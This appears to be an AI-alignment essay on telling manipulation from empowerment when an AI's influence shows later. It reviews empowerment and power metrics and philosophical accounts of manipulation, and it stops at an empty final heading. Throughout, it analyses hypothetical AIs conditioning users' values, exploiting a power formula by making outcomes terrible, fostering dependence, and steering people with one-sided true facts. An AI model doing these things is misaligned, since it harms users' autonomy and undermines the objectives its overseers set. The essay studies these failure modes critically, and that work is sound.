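# Telling manipulation from empowerment when an AI's influence shows its effects later

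## Early acts, later effects, and five test cases

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human preferences. Most of its methods treat those preferences as fixed. With these methods, developers work out what a person wants, express it as a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), and train the system to score well. But people's preferences change, and the system can contribute to that change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a recommender system which changes what people do online also changes, as a side effect, what they prefer. They call for a new discipline, "Preference Science", to study this, and they distinguish mere preference change from permissible change and from manipulation.

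Manipulation is hardest to tell from empowerment when time passes between an AI's action and its effects. Suppose an AI acts on Monday and a person makes a choice on Friday. By Friday she has changed a little, partly because of the AI. She may care about different things, or she may have money or skills that she lacked before. Did the AI empower her or manipulate her? To empower her is to increase her power, which is the degree to which outcomes depend on her values through her own actions. Several researchers have tried to make power in this sense measurable. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

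Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, explains in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* why manipulation and empowerment are hard to tell apart. We want AIs to help people achieve their goals, but those goals are unsettled and open to influence. An AI can change them in ways we would call counsel or in ways we would call brainwashing, and Byrnes finds it very hard to state a principled difference.

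### Three times and two routes

The gap between Monday's act and Friday's effect has already come up in debates about law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that the European Union's AI law should cover people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system may distort preferences at a time T1 and harmfully change behaviour at a much later time T2.

The time of judgment is the moment whose preferences someone uses to evaluate the act, which need not be the moment when they evaluate it. A critic looking back in December can judge Monday's act by the person's preferences on Monday, by her preferences on Friday, or by those she has formed since, and the answers may conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future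 request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant should refuse if the earlier Alice has authority, but order the food if the current Alice does.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same question about moral preferences that shift over time. It allows that some shifts are "legitimate", which an AI should follow, and others "illegitimate", which an AI might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the shift. A judgment has a better claim to being legitimate if the person reached it after thinking over all the information in front of her.

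The AI's act on Monday can affect her choice on Friday in two ways. It can change her resources, which are the money, tools, skills, information and options that let her act on whatever values she has. Or it can change the values themselves, the things she cares about for their own sake.

Real acts often use both. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites survey research that links people's core values to the conditions they grew up in, including economic security. So even a gift of money might change someone's values, if it were large enough and came early enough in her life. The paper also collects considerable evidence that preferences change without AI involvement. Hungry people weigh risks and delays differently. People plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it becomes available, and after choosing between two things they often come to like the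 chosen one more. A change in someone's values over a week therefore proves little about the AI. The term "value change" covers only the difference that the AI caused, good or bad.

### Values and plans

A lot of what looks like a change in values is only a change of plan. A person is about to walk to the shop when the AI tells her it is closed, so she stays at home. The AI has caused her to stop wanting to go to the shop, but she still cares about everything she cared about before. She has only learned that walking there won't get her what she wants.

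The example comes from Max Harms, another alignment researcher, in an exchange with Byrnes. Harms had proposed penalising AIs that change people's values. Byrnes objected that even plainly true information can change what a person wants, so the proposal seemed to penalise giving people any information. Harms replied that news of a closed shop changes his plan, whereas intense stories about the suffering of pigs might change how much he cares about pigs, and his proposal targeted only that deeper kind of change. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying he had perhaps overstated the point.

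Harms's reply relies on a rough division of the mind into two parts. One part models the world, and its model can be true or false. The other part, where he places values, judges how desirable various states of the world would be. A plan draws on both, so new facts can overturn a plan without changing the values. This fits the psychological research on goals that Kanwal and Tran review, in which people often keep a goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change.

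In practice, this distinction doesn't match the one between informing someone and working on her feelings, because all the stories about pigs might be true. Harms says he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. An observer also can't always tell from someone's behaviour which kind of change has happened. A person who stops buying pork on Friday may have learned that pork gives her a rash, or she may have started to care about pigs.

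### Equally content on Friday

Asking the person on Friday whether she is satisfied is not enough to tell manipulation from empowerment, because she could say yes in both of the following cases. In *the grant*, the AI gives her money on Monday, and on Friday she can spend it as she likes. In *the conditioning*, the AI spends the week making her want whatever is easiest to supply, then provides it on Friday.

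Let *d* be what she gets on Friday and let *v* be her values, a function that scores each outcome. Her satisfaction is then *v(d)*, and changing either *d* or *v* can raise it. Suppose that on Monday she would score a weekend by the sea at 9 and a weekend of free videos at 2. With the grant, she pays for the trip, and *v*(sea) = 9. With the conditioning, her values change to *v′*, she gets the videos, and *v′*(videos) = 9. Her satisfaction is 9 in both cases. Asking more probing questions about how happy she is would not distinguish them, since in both cases she is honest and clear about how she feels.

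Nobody has to intend this. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice with an assistant whose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health brings more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her bad diet, and Alice ends up "truly satisfied", although her earlier self might find the outcome horrifying. Drawing on earlier work, Carroll and colleagues worry that an AI optimised in a simple way for people's future preferences will influence them to be easier to satisfy. Such an objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that the AI can score higher by changing the person.

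Kanwal and Tran draw the same lesson for alignment as a whole, arguing that if it means only satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Byrnes gives an extreme case in a footnote: a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing.

The problem also arises without AI. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the satisfaction of wants counts, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, because he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive preferences. *Sen and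 the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, reports that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum share Elster's complaint that people adapt to deprivation, which is likely to distort their assessments of their own well-being.

Isaiah Berlin found the same problem in his own theory of liberty, which had treated liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In a later passage, which the Mises Institute quotes, he concedes that on this view he could make people freer by eliminating their desires or by conditioning them.

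The conditioning case is harder than the fox's in two ways. The fox is mistaken about the grapes and could be corrected, but the conditioned person need not have any false beliefs, because the conditioning changed what she likes. Also, nobody was manipulating the fox, whereas here the same AI shapes what the person wants and decides what to supply.

### Ordinary and wholesale manipulation

"Conditioning" could mean anything from a week of flattering messages to brain surgery, and philosophers discuss these extremes in largely separate literatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) starts with everyday cases. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X and has already tried giving her reasons. He might now exaggerate the advantages of X, nag her, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or make her doubt her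 own judgment so that she will rely on his. The entry calls such tactics ordinary manipulation, but allows that the label may depend on the details. For instance, if Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

In the free will literature, "manipulation" usually means something much more drastic, in which someone programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or radical indoctrination. The Encyclopedia calls this global manipulation. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think the victim loses her free will. Some of them also argue that living in a deterministic universe would be like being such a victim, and that free will and determinism are therefore incompatible.

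For a judgment made on Friday, the important difference is how many of the person's earlier values remain to inform it. Irving wants to influence one choice. Whatever he does to Tonya's view of X and Y, she keeps nearly all of her other values, and she can resent the manipulation if she later recognizes it. Wholesale reprogramming removes the values that would have led her to object. The conditioning falls somewhere between. The AI makes a lasting change to a few of her wants, but it may have used only ordinary methods such as repetition and reward. There is little theory about such intermediate cases. The Encyclopedia asks whether ordinary manipulation might do on a small scale what global manipulation does completely, and it finds that few people have studied the connection.

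### A lesson, a shield and a wish

The grant and the conditioning are easy to classify because the grant works only through her resources and the conditioning only through her values. Three more cases suggest that this difference is not always enough to tell help from manipulation.

In *the lesson*, the person asks the AI on Monday for a philosophy lesson. The AI gives it, and by Friday she cares about something she was indifferent to before, such as the welfare of people who will be born centuries from now. She did not ask for this particular change and could hardly have described it in advance. The AI influences her by changing her values, as it does in the conditioning, yet most people would call the lesson education.

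A formal description of an AI's influence may not show whether it is manipulation or empowerment. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which he wants to see conspiracy content. They point out that exactly the same mathematics fits a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

In *the shield*, a propagandist is trying to change a person's values. On Monday she asks the AI to block him, and it does. On Friday her values are the same as on Monday, but without the AI she would by then care about what the propagandist wanted her to care about. The AI has therefore made a large difference to her values. This counts as a value change in the sense given above, and she requested it.

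*The exercise wish* is the most awkward of the five. On Monday the person wants to become someone who wants to exercise, but she distrusts being altered and would not let an AI rearrange her brain to bring this about. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) distinguishes people's preferences about how their preferences will evolve from their preferences about what causes the change. For example, people generally welcome self-development, in which they change their own preferences by gathering knowledge or experience. The person in the exercise wish wants the new preference but objects to the most direct way of acquiring it.

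Unlike the other four cases, this one does not specify what the AI does. The AI could leave her alone, or it could tell her when the gym is open, which would affect only her plans. It could coax her a little every day until she enjoys running, or ask her when and how, if at all, she wants its help changing. If it simply changes her, she will wake up on Friday eager to run, as she had hoped, and she may no longer mind how it happened.

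## Measuring whether a person has gained power

The grant looks like the simplest of the five cases because the AI gives the person more resources and leaves her values alone. But anyone who says the grant empowers her should be able to say how much power she had on Monday and how much she has on Friday. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this.

### Influence in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence as if the world were a communication channel. The agent puts a message in by acting, and the message comes out as the state in which the world ends up. An agent that can get many different messages through has a lot of influence. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines the quantity as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. With *A* for the action and *S′* for the later state:

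*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits someone gains about the later state by knowing the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the actions at random. If each action has only one possible result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, so *E* is 3 bits for a person who can bring about eight.

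Taking the maximum matters because an even choice among actions can understate how many options an agent has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent chose evenly among them, its choice would carry only about 0.05 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because the one different action would rarely come up. The agent has two distinct options, so the maximum comes from choosing the different action half the time, which gives log 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit).

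These researchers use "empowerment" to mean the amount of influence an agent has in a given situation. An AI empowers a person, in the ordinary sense, when it raises that amount. The influence is only potential, since an agent can work out how it could affect the world and then do nothing. This definition fits the grant, because money in the bank adds to what the person could do even if she never spends it.

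She also has to know about it. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which depends on how the world responds to an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it responds. If the AI pays money into her account and never tells her, only her objective empowerment rises. A thermostat that isn't wired to anything gives her only subjective empowerment, if she believes it works. When the AI in the exercise wish tells her the gym's opening hours, she learns about influence over the world that she already had.

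### Assistants trained to raise it

Channel capacity is hard to compute, so researchers who wanted assistants to increase it for a human had to approximate it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, report that in 2020 Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the final states would vary if the human acted at random. This measure is crude because an important option adds very little to the variation if a human acting at random would rarely reach it.

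*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a learned estimate instead. Its algorithm records a human and an assistant acting together and trains a model to match actions with the future states that tend to follow them. It then scores the assistant by the difference between two matches. One takes account of the human's action and the other leaves it out:

*r* = (*φ*(*s*, *a*ᴿ, *a*ᴴ) − *φ′*(*s*, *a*ᴿ)) · *ψ*(*g*)

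In this formula, *s* is the present state, *a*ᴿ and *a*ᴴ are the assistant's and the human's actions, *g* is a future state, and *φ*, *φ′* and *ψ* are the learned representations. If the human's action adds nothing to the forecast of what happens next, the assistant's score is zero. The method alternates between learning the representations and training the assistant on this score with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant never has to guess what the human wants.

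*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models. It argues that current training methods often encourage agents to finish tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the human. Its method, Empower, learns from existing text and needs no human ratings. It raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding questions by an average of 192% over a baseline trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also reports an 18-person user study against a strong baseline. The simulated result is good evidence of power over the problem at hand, but weak evidence about a real programmer's skills or tastes a month later, because a simulated programmer hardly has either.

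### Influence over things that nobody wants

Channel capacity does not depend on what anyone might care about. A person locked in a room with a panel that can turn the wallpaper any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of influence. If an AI replaces the panel with a door that leads to her home, her office, the shops or the sea, she has only 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the problem is general, in that an assistant that maximises channel capacity can choose an interface that gives the human broad influence over irrelevant details instead of one that lets her attain every goal she might have.

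Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to count goals. They take a wide family of goals that a person might have, such as being at the sea on Saturday. For each goal *g* they estimate *V*(*g*), the probability that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is then:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

If a person can choose freely among *k* goals and be sure of reaching whichever she picks, the measure gives her log₂ *k* bits. Each outcome's probability is raised to the exponent *ζ*, which is set above 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles. With *ζ* = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and therefore 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can get any of the four with probability ½, so her sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

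Heitzig and Potham call their measure "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power because they assume that people act partly out of habit, follow social norms, lack information and make mistakes, all of which lower *V*. An AI that maximises *W* therefore has a reason to inform people and even to improve their thinking, as Heitzig and Potham intend. This influence incentive is fairly benign, since such changes make people better at getting whatever they want.

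Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. High goal revelation means that a person's goals affect the world, but not that she achieves them. Suppose someone rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor. An observer who knows the wiring can still tell where each passenger wanted to go, and the lift's channel capacity is unchanged, but passengers who trust the labels end up on the wrong floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal attainment ensures a certain amount of revelation, and that revelation ensures at least as much channel capacity, but that high capacity ensures neither of the others. In their simulations of random environments, the three quantities were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. They do not claim that any of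 the three is a safe objective for an AI.

### Queen Alice and her servants

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI forms no beliefs about which goals a person actually has. Max Harms proposed a measure in 2024 that instead starts from a person's values and isolates the effect those values have through her actions.

His calculation has two halves. For the first half, let a person with values *v* choose her action according to those values, and use *v* to score what happens. For the second half, draw some other values *v′* at random, let her choose the action that someone with *v′* would choose, and score what happens by *v* again. Her power is the average of the first half minus the average of the second:

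power(*v*) = E[*v*(*d*), when she acts on *v*] − E[*v*(*d*), when she acts on *v′*]

As before, *d* is what she gets. Harms added a refinement because other people might respond to her values directly, for example by reading her face. In both halves, he makes everything except her action respond to *v′*. The halves then differ only in her action, so any difference in the result must have come through it.

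He illustrates this with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The first half comes to 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5. In the second half, her order follows random values, so every food is equally likely and the average is (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31.

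| What happens to Alice's order | Acting on her own values | Acting on random values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants get it right 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | about 31 |
| Servants always get it right | 70 | 13.3 | about 57 |
| Servants ignore it and read her body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| The AI makes her order pizza, whatever her values | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Better servants give Alice more power, as one would hope. The result for servants who read her body language is more surprising. In real life they would bring her pizza at every meal, and she would have no complaints about the food. But they would bring pizza regardless of what she ordered, so what she does makes no difference. Harms first tried comparing her action with doing nothing, but gave up that version because of servants like these.

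A reader raised the forced order in the last row in a later discussion of Harms's essay, worrying that an AI which found pizza the easiest thing to provide would pressure people into ordering it. Harms answered that a person whose orders no longer depend on her values has no power under his formula, even if the servants obey every order perfectly. The figure of 80 in the table assumes perfect obedience.

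This measure distinguishes the grant from the conditioning, which measures of satisfaction could not do. With the grant, the person spends the weekend by the sea if she books it and at home if she doesn't, so her power over her weekend goes up. With the conditioning, she gets free videos whatever she might have asked for, so her power over her weekend is zero.

### Why a power measure permits brainwashing

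A problem arises if the AI both conditions her and gives her the money. She can then spend the weekend however she likes, but the AI has determined what she likes. Her power is still as high as if the AI had only given her the money.

To get a general measure of power, Harms repeats Alice's calculation for every set of values she might have and takes an average. Simpler values get more weight, and the weights don't depend on what she actually wants. Harms fixes the weights because if they followed her real probabilities of having various values, the AI could raise her measured power by changing those probabilities, typically by making her values more random. He defines an AI's empowerment of a person as the power she can expect under its policy minus the power she could expect if it did nothing.

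But because the list is fixed, the measure also doesn't penalise the AI for rewriting the values she has. Averaged over all the values in the example, Alice's power with her 70% servants is about 23. Suppose an AI could give her a treatment that makes her order her favourite food every time, rather than nine times in ten, but also makes her love broccoli and loathe pizza. The average rises to about 28, and the calculation doesn't include her change of taste. Harms wrote that an AI pursuing empowerment alone would reshape people's values entirely if that increased their power, so he combined empowerment with a separate penalty for changing values.

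Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same gap, for much the same reason. Their AI considers goals that a person might have instead of her actual ones, which protects her from an AI that guesses her goals wrongly. It also means that she could swap one goal for another without changing *W*.

Jacob Cannell, who argued for empowerment in the 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, has accepted a version of this point. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes complained that Cannell had raised the problem of manipulable desires and then dismissed it in a sentence, saying that powerful AIs would have to overcome it anyway. Byrnes took him to mean that an AI would learn to avoid being manipulated and then extend the idea to people. Byrnes doubted that this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips only has to keep wanting them,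 whereas people are still working out what they want and object to manipulation because of how it affects that process.

Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view, and agreed that an AI seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous. He also conceded that an AI working to empower people could find that manipulating them was the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thought any approach to alignment has to make the same trade-off, as parents do with their children, so he didn't count this against empowerment in particular. But people let parents shape a small child's values partly because the child has few settled ones to override, and they would not let anyone do the same to an adult for the sake of her potential.

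### The minus sign

In 2025 Harms withdrew his formula because of a different and worse flaw. The formula subtracts one number from another, and the number it subtracts is how good the world looks to someone whose action came from random values. An AI with enough control can raise the result by making the world look terrible to that person.

Suppose that Alice always orders her favourite of the three foods in her kitchen, and that there is also a fourth dish, gruel, which every possible Alice scores at −100. If the servants simply obey her, her average power is about 50, because the best of three randomly scored foods is worth about 50 on average and a random order is worth 0. Suppose instead that the servants bring gruel whenever her order agrees with her body language, and obey her otherwise.

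In the first half of the calculation, her order follows *v* and her body language follows *v′*. They disagree two times in three, and then she gets her favourite; otherwise she gets gruel. Her average score is ⅔ × 50 − ⅓ × 100 = 0. In the second half, her order and body language both follow *v′*, so they always agree and she gets gruel every time, for a score of −100. The servants have doubled her power to 0 − (−100) = 100. But the real Alice's order and body language both come from her own values, so she eats gruel at every meal.

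Harms describes the same policy on a larger scale. The AI checks whether a person's actions match her values. It obeys her if they don't match, and otherwise makes the universe as bad as possible by the widest range of values. Since people's actions normally match their values, the AI would rarely obey. Harms found the error while working through a toy problem. None of the other researchers who read his essay seem to have noticed it, though he says few people had checked the mathematics closely.

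The obvious repair is to drop the second half of the formula and keep only the average score when people act on their own values. Obedient servants still score about 50 on average and servants who read Alice's body language score 0, so the verdict on them doesn't change. But Harms worries about what the AI would do when a person's instructions are ambiguous. It would do best by serving whatever most of the person's possible values have in common, and if most of them favour an AI that gathers power on their behalf, it might gather power until the person gave clearer instructions. He also considered adding another layer of random values, but this made the formula more complicated and kept the minus sign. He recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

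### Is anyone worse off with the AI switched on?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs no single number for power. Take a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal *P*, compare how well she could do by the standard of *P* with the AI on and with the AI off. The AI is "non-obstructive" for that set if switching it on never leaves her worse off:

*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off), for every *P* in the set

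In Turner's simplest example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses for her, and pancakes become a third option. Suppose it always picks pancakes. Anyone who likes pancakes best benefits, but anyone who prefers dogs or donuts to pancakes would have done better to leave it off. An AI that always picked dogs would obstruct people who wanted donuts. Without the AI, the person has fewer options, but she chooses among them herself.

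Turner connects this to manipulation. If he asks an AI to help him choose shoes and ends up with blue ones no matter what he liked beforehand, then the AI has probably manipulated him, and it has kept him from satisfying most of the preferences he might have had. He can conclude this without a theory of what happened in the conversation or evidence about what the AI intended.

Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends on which goals are in the set, and nobody would want the set to include a torturer's goals. It also depends on what would have happened with the AI off. Turner notes that if a hostile AI were about to arrive anyway, an AI that killed everyone first would still qualify as non-obstructive. He suggests measuring effects over a reasonable period, such as a year.

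Turner's comparison includes a function that turns each goal into a plan of action for the person, and this plan can be understood in two ways. If it is her best route to the goal, the conditioning may pass, because someone who still wanted the sea on Friday could ignore the videos and go. If it is what she would actually do, including how she would respond to a week of persuasion, the conditioning fails, because she started out wanting the sea and ended up on the sofa. But on the second reading, the lesson can also fail, because a person who wanted to spend her savings on travel, and gives them away after learning about future generations, has done badly by her original goal.

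### Help that costs something later

An unconditional grant of money raises a person's power on nearly any of these measures, but the effect of real help with resources is often less clear.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person plans for the worst thing that the AI has not ruled out. Suppose she has a grant that the AI can withdraw. On Tuesday she could buy a train ticket to the sea with her own money, then use the grant to pay for the hotel on Friday. But she assumes that the grant will be gone by Friday, so she doesn't buy the ticket and can't get to the sea, even if the AI never meant to withdraw the money. If the AI makes a binding promise not to withdraw it, she buys the ticket and her power goes up. Heitzig and Potham assume this much caution to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and they don't claim that people are really so cautious.

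The promise also matters because of a distinction the philosopher Adam Bales draws in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* between power to do things and power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power over someone need not be bad. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who tells the players what to do, with their consent and for their benefit. He calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, and on the definition he uses, having the power is enough, even if its holder never uses it. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests that one factor is whether its holder could use it against the other person's interests. An AI that can cut off her income whenever it likes could do so. The grant then gives her more power to do things but also gives the AI power over her, and a measure that counts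 only the goals she can reach misses the second effect.

Now suppose the gift changes her tastes. For a year the AI pays for her to travel first class, and then the money runs out. She can afford the same things as before, so her power is back where it started on every measure described so far. But she used to enjoy second class and now finds it miserable. This is the reverse of the fox's problem, because she has adapted to plenty instead of deprivation. Whether this is a harm or merely a downside of a good year depends on which of her tastes we use to judge it, and power measures average over possible tastes so that no one has to make that choice.

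Dependence on the helper is probably the most common of these problems. Say that a programmer can solve 20% of a certain kind of problem alone and 60% with an AI. After a year of using it, she still solves 60% with its help, but only 10% without. Measuring her power with the AI available will show a large gain that lasts all year, while measuring it after the AI goes away will show that she has lost half of her original ability. Both measurements are correct, so an estimate that adds up her power over time has to include the chance that the AI will disappear, become expensive or start making demands. She may also overestimate her own power, because she has had no occasion to find out what she can no longer do alone. If she does find out, the AI's ability to withdraw its help gives it much more power over her than it had at the start, even though it has done only what she asked.

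Finally, the AI can increase one person's power at other people's expense. For example, it could reserve every seat on a train so that person can decide at the last minute whether to go, leaving no seats for anyone else. Bales argues that gaining power to do things can come at others' expense but doesn't have to. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth while making other people more capable, and a new mining technique can leave both its inventor and others with more resources. But easily acquired stocks of some resources are limited, so one party's gain can leave others with less even if nobody steals anything.

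An AI that measures only its own user's power would treat the empty seats as pure gain. Heitzig and Potham's AI considers everyone's power and gives extra weight to those who have little. In the version they suggest, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/*X*, where *X* is roughly the number of goals each person can reliably reach. If two people can each reach 4 goals, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If one can reach 16 and the other only 1, their total power in bits is the same, but the sum is 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06. The AI therefore prefers the equal arrangement. It would reserve all the seats only if, on this scale, she gained more from the last-minute choice than all the other passengers together lost from missing their trips.

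## How the influence works and what the AI aims at

A measure of power doesn't show whether the AI chose a person's wants for her, but we can also judge the AI by how it influenced her. If manipulation is a way of acting, as lying is, a critic can identify it when it happens, without waiting for the effects or choosing between her preferences before and after the influence.

### Bypassing, tricking and pressing

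The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking her, or pressuring her.

The usual examples of bypassing reason are hypnosis, subliminal advertising and behavioural conditioning. In the popular imagination, these can change what someone does without her thinking it over. According to the Encyclopedia, this wildly exaggerates their power. Conditioning fits the definition well. If the AI praises the person every time she opens a video, she may come to like videos without considering whether they deserve it. But the definition is narrow. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, she goes on deliberating, so his tactics wouldn't count. Broadening the definition to cover every influence that works by something other than reasons would include too much. Dressing up for a job interview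 would count as manipulation, and so would showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does whenever the pictures told them nothing new.

On the second view, a manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind. The obvious example is a false belief, but Robert Noggle, who defended this view in 1996, also included emotions that don't suit the situation and attention fixed on things that hardly matter. Supporters of the view disagree about whether the influencer must think the state of mind is faulty or whether it must be faulty in fact. Suppose the AI sincerely teaches someone a bad argument for caring about future generations, and philosophers find the flaw ten years later. The AI made an honest mistake on the first version of the view, but on the second it may have manipulated her, and nobody could have known until the flaw was found.

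Pressure means attaching a bad consequence to refusing, though not one bad enough to amount to coercion. In an early example from medical ethics, a patient takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because the doctor would be upset if he didn't. A delay gives an AI time to acquire a means of applying pressure. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, show her too little attention. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. So even the grant could be manipulative, if taking the money on Monday makes the person feel on Friday that she can't turn down the AI's suggestions.

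A manipulator can sometimes control what his target does without influencing her mind. In a case from Joel Rudinow, a malingerer convinces a policeman that he is suicidal, and the policeman takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. An AI could do something similar by filling a person's calendar until she has time only for videos. Claudia Mills would not call this manipulation, since she uses the word only for tampering with how someone thinks or feels. The label matters less than usual here because the person loses power, and a measure like Heitzig and Potham's would show the loss.

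### Hidden influence, announced and forgotten

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target weak points in how people make decisions. The definition looks promising for delayed effects, since someone who doesn't know that anything has happened has no reason to check later.

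Now suppose that the AI announces the conditioning in advance. On Monday it tells the person that it will praise her all week for watching free videos, so that by Friday she will prefer them to the sea, and then it does so. If manipulation has to be hidden, this isn't manipulation, although the result is the same. In Alan Strudler's version of the idea, a method is manipulative when it works only because the target doesn't know about it. This suggests testing whether the praise still works once the AI has told her about it. If it stops working, the unannounced version relied on secrecy. If it still works, Strudler's condition doesn't apply, but this is hardly to the AI's credit, because the warning doesn't help her resist.

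The announcement gives her a chance to refuse on Monday, but it doesn't change how the praise affects her on Wednesday, so announced conditioning is probably still manipulation. Plenty of everyday manipulation is just as open. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone doesn't hide what he is doing or why.

Forgetting raises the opposite problem. Suppose the AI argues openly for a view on Monday, and by Friday the person remembers the conclusion but not the conversation. She is now under an influence she isn't aware of. If we check for covertness at the time of the effect, the AI counts as a manipulator only because she forgot something. Every primary-school teacher would count as one too, since pupils remember what they were taught but forget the lessons. It makes more sense to check for covertness at the time of the act.

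But when the influence is spread over a week of messages, there is no single time of the act, and she may notice each message while missing the pattern. The second half of the definition helps here because it covers whether she could easily find out. If the AI keeps a record of what it said and why, and she can look it up on Friday, its influence stays open even if she never looks. Deleting the record would conceal the influence, because she could no longer look up what she had forgotten.

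Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy has to test that claim empirically. If this is right, proof that an AI acted covertly doesn't show that the person later lost any autonomy.

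### True facts from one side

An AI may also be able to manipulate someone using only true facts. Suppose ten equally strong facts bear on whether people today can do much for people born centuries from now, five in favour and five against. The person starts at even odds. Each fact in favour should double her odds and each fact against should halve them, so learning all ten would leave her where she started. If the AI teaches her only the five in favour, and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is about 97% confidence.

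Noggle could say that such a lesson misdirects her attention. The Encyclopedia also says that choosing which accurate information to present might be manipulative. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* went further, saying that if someone is already mistaken, or unsure what she wants, you can probably steer her actions while only making her beliefs more correct.

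But every lesson leaves something out. Some people make a similar point in defence of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. They argue that a surgeon has to mention either the 90% of patients who survive an operation or the 10% who die, so picking the wording deliberately isn't manipulative. The Encyclopedia answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

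So it matters why the AI picked those five facts. If the person asked for the case in favour and knows that this is what she got, the AI has done nothing wrong. If the AI picked them to win her over and let her think they were a fair sample, it manipulated her. If the lesson changed only her beliefs, the damage can be repaired later, because her odds will return to even whenever she comes across the other five facts. But if she has come to care about future people for their own sake, learning that she can do little for them may not undo that.

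### Indifference to reasons

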